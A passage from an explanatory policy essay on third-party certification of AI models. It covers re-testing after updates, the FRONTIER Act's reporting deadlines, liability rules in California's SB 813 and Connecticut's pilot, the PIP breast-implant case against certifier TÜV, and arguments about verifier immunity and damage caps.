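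If a fixed expiry date were the only rule, a one-year certificate would describe the version in use only during January. For the other 11 months, hospitals would use versions that nobody outside the company had tested. Fixed expiry is still useful as a backstop, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a change.

The certifier could instead re-test after every material change. How often it re-tests would then depend on what counts as material. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which sets up the state's pilot for verifiers, gives as examples changes to a model's training data, deployment context or intended use. Verifiers in the pilot must have procedures for reassessing a model after such a change and, if necessary, suspending its verification. The FRONTIER Act would leave the detailed criteria for frontier models to the Under Secretary, but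 its examples of a substantial modification include releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it.

A numerical limit would be clearer for a product like StrokeMark. Suppose an update counts as material if the share of strokes the model finds falls by more than one percentage point. If each of the 11 updates lowered that share by 0.3 points, none would trigger a re-test, but by December it would have fallen from 96% to 92.7% and the model would no longer meet the standard. The certifier should compare each update with the version it certified, not with the previous month's. The certifier should also do the measuring, since a vendor that wants to avoid a re-test has a reason to call every update minor.

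Re-testing also takes time. If three updates in a year were material and each re-test took four weeks, hospitals would spend 12 weeks of that year on an uncertified version, unless the vendor kept the old one available until the new one passed. Requiring the vendor to do so is sensible for most updates. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait, so the certificate could allow it for 30 days while the certifier tests it.

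Automated checks are much faster. The certifier's software could send scans to each new version and score the answers within hours. But with only 200 stroke scans, the certifier can't reliably distinguish a model that finds 96% of strokes from one that finds 94%. The vendor may also keep the scans. If the certifier drew 200 at random from its 2,000 stroke scans every month, the vendor would have seen about 72% of the 2,000 after a year. Running each version in a secure enclave or on the certifier's own computer would prevent the vendor from collecting the scans.

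Brundage and colleagues would combine the three. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the model's answers and settings. For StrokeMark, this could mean a full test every year, a short check of each update, and another full test if the check found a problem. Most of the 11 updates would then need only the short check.

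### Seven days to correct a finding, 72 hours to report a danger

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, a licensed verifier would have to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The same deadline would apply if its recommended corrections were no longer enough, or if something in the developer's formal response had become inaccurate.

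The seven days would start when the verifier determines that its earlier finding is no longer valid, not when the developer changes the model. Suppose a developer changes a model on 1 March and the verifier makes that determination on 10 April. It must report by 17 April. If it reports that day, the developer has until 24 April to reply, the verifier has until 1 May to judge the reply, and the government must have both by 8 May. A verifier could take months to investigate and still meet the seven-day deadline, so the rule works only if somebody also checks how closely verifiers watch the models.

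A verifier would have only 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Unless the order provided otherwise, the suspension would also cover versions made by modifying the model's weights, so the developer could not escape it by fine-tuning the model slightly. Modified versions should stay suspended until someone shows that they are safe, and they should not inherit the original model's certificate until someone has tested them.

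The bill would require developers to publish a version of each regular report, but not of supplemental reports. The public could therefore keep relying on a favourable report for months after the verifier had told the government it was wrong. A certifier of hospital products should publish a suspension on the day it takes effect, even if the reasons have to stay confidential for a while.

### What a certificate does for the vendor in court

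California began with the strongest legal protection. The March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have created an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if the model was certified by an approved private certifier at the time of the injury. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the injured person proves the defendant was careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

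The shield also protected companies that used certified AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

SB 813's author agreed to weaken its liability shield to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

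StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that the governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also drops the presumption and makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. AI Frontiers described SB 813 as having failed, but the bill passed without the shield.

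Connecticut's pilot, which runs from July 2027 to June 2030, lets a defendant use a verification as evidence when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage. The harm must fall within the scope the state approved for the verifier. The defendant can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. Suppose a verifier were approved to check both how often StrokeMark misses strokes and how well it protects patients' records. The vendor could show the court its verification if a patient sued over a missed stroke, but not if a patient sued only over a loss of privacy.

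The Connecticut General Assembly also made exceptions for anyone who acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. Read literally, the exceptions remove the whole rule in these cases, including its limits on when the evidence is admissible, but the legislators presumably meant to remove only the benefit.

### Whether legal protection makes AI safer

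Supporters of the original SB 813 argued that legal protection would encourage companies to seek certification. Certification was to be voluntary, and a vendor that sought it would have to pay fees, reveal secrets and risk a bad result, so it needed something in return. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would also encourage investment and greater care. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought traditional agencies would struggle to keep up with AI.

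The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis argued against this immunity because a company that can't lose a negligence suit has less reason to look for new dangers once it has its certificate. A company that deploys a certified model even has a reason not to look, because knowing about a danger might make a later injury seem intentional. Certifiers would also compete to offer the easiest route to immunity. The analysis notes that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

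The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. The court can then decide whether the standard was adequate. Some business groups also opposed the bill, for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear.

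The opponents have the better argument about the full shield. It would protect a vendor equally whether the certifier had been strict or lax, so the vendor would have good reason to choose a lax one. A certificate that serves only as evidence is worth more if the certifier can defend its work under questioning, which gives vendors some reason to choose a good certifier. But this may not be enough to attract many vendors to a voluntary scheme. Large buyers could add a stronger incentive by refusing to buy uncertified models, which would not limit injured patients' ability to sue.

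Certificates can also help the injured person. If a hospital used StrokeMark on a child, the words "Not tested: Children" could be used against the hospital in court.

### The PIP breast implants

A medical scandal has tested more thoroughly than any AI case whether people can sue a careless certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system, a step that allowed the implants to carry the European CE marking.

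PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and hid its own gel during their annual visits. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) maintains that the rules required the certifier to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

PIP became insolvent, so patients sought compensation from the certifier, TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. German courts asked the European Union's highest court what EU law had required of TÜV.

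The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the certifier had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also said that certifiers' involvement was meant to protect patients, and it left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

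French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV, the German certifier in the breast implant case, was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, while the German courts that had ruled by then did not. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015. France's highest court threw out that ruling in 2018, as Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reported, and sent the case to Paris.

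In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence reached the opposite conclusion in two related cases. In its statement, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court said the duty of vigilance was stronger for products suspected of being risky, such as breast implants. According to the court, TÜV should have compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it made. The court considered that the mismatch was obvious for several years and should have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud.

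Comparing a factory's gel purchases with its implant output takes only arithmetic. A hypothetical factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, with 300 grams of gel in each, needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of approved gel, the rest must have come from somewhere else.

The Aix court upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV certified. A hospital that uses AI should therefore record which version read each patient's scan. Dates can matter just as much. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

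In May 2023 France's highest court ruled on four appeals. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, and quoted its finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV Rheinland stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon. Both accounts can be true if the court accepted that TÜV was at fault but sent back other questions, such as who could claim. The litigation was still going on 13 years after the fraud came to light.

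An AI certifier that reads only the vendor's documents could make the same mistake as TÜV. A vendor could submit one model for testing and sell hospitals a cheaper one. The certifier can check for this without accusing anyone, by buying access through an ordinary customer account, sending the scans it used in the test and comparing the answers. For a large developer, the computing records that AAL-3 auditors examine would serve the same purpose as PIP's gel invoices.

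### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would rule out most claims like those against TÜV. Victims could sue a verifier for death or serious physical injury, but only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. A verifier that held a licence when it assessed a model would otherwise be immune from federal and state lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk of that model. If the verifier had followed the bill and the government's rules, its conduct could not count as wilful misconduct.

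A verifier would owe nothing for carelessness. If it deliberately approved a dangerous model, it still would not be liable for property damage, although the bill counts more than $1 billion of such damage as a catastrophe. The immunity would cover only licensed verifiers, not the annual compliance auditors or the developer. But victims might have nobody to sue if the developer went bankrupt, as PIP did.

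There is a reasonable argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability. A catastrophe could cost thousands of times what a verifier earns from assessing a model, so a small firm that does excellent work might still refuse the risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability, a condition the FRONTIER Act doesn't meet.

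Under the bill, the main penalty left for a careless verifier is losing its licence. That could end its business, but it may not be enough to deter false passes. In the earlier example with re-testing, a false pass gained the certifier $2 million but carried a 24% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $4.8 million. If $15 million of that $20 million would have been damages, immunity cuts the expected loss to $1.2 million, and a false pass becomes profitable again.

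A cap on damages would be a better compromise. If the certifier in the example had to pay up to $5 million, ten times its yearly fee of $500,000, its expected loss from a false pass would be $2.4 million and it would no longer profit from giving one. The victims of a catastrophe would still recover only a small part of their losses from the certifier, so the developer would need liability insurance, as AI Frontiers proposes, or enough money to pay the rest itself.
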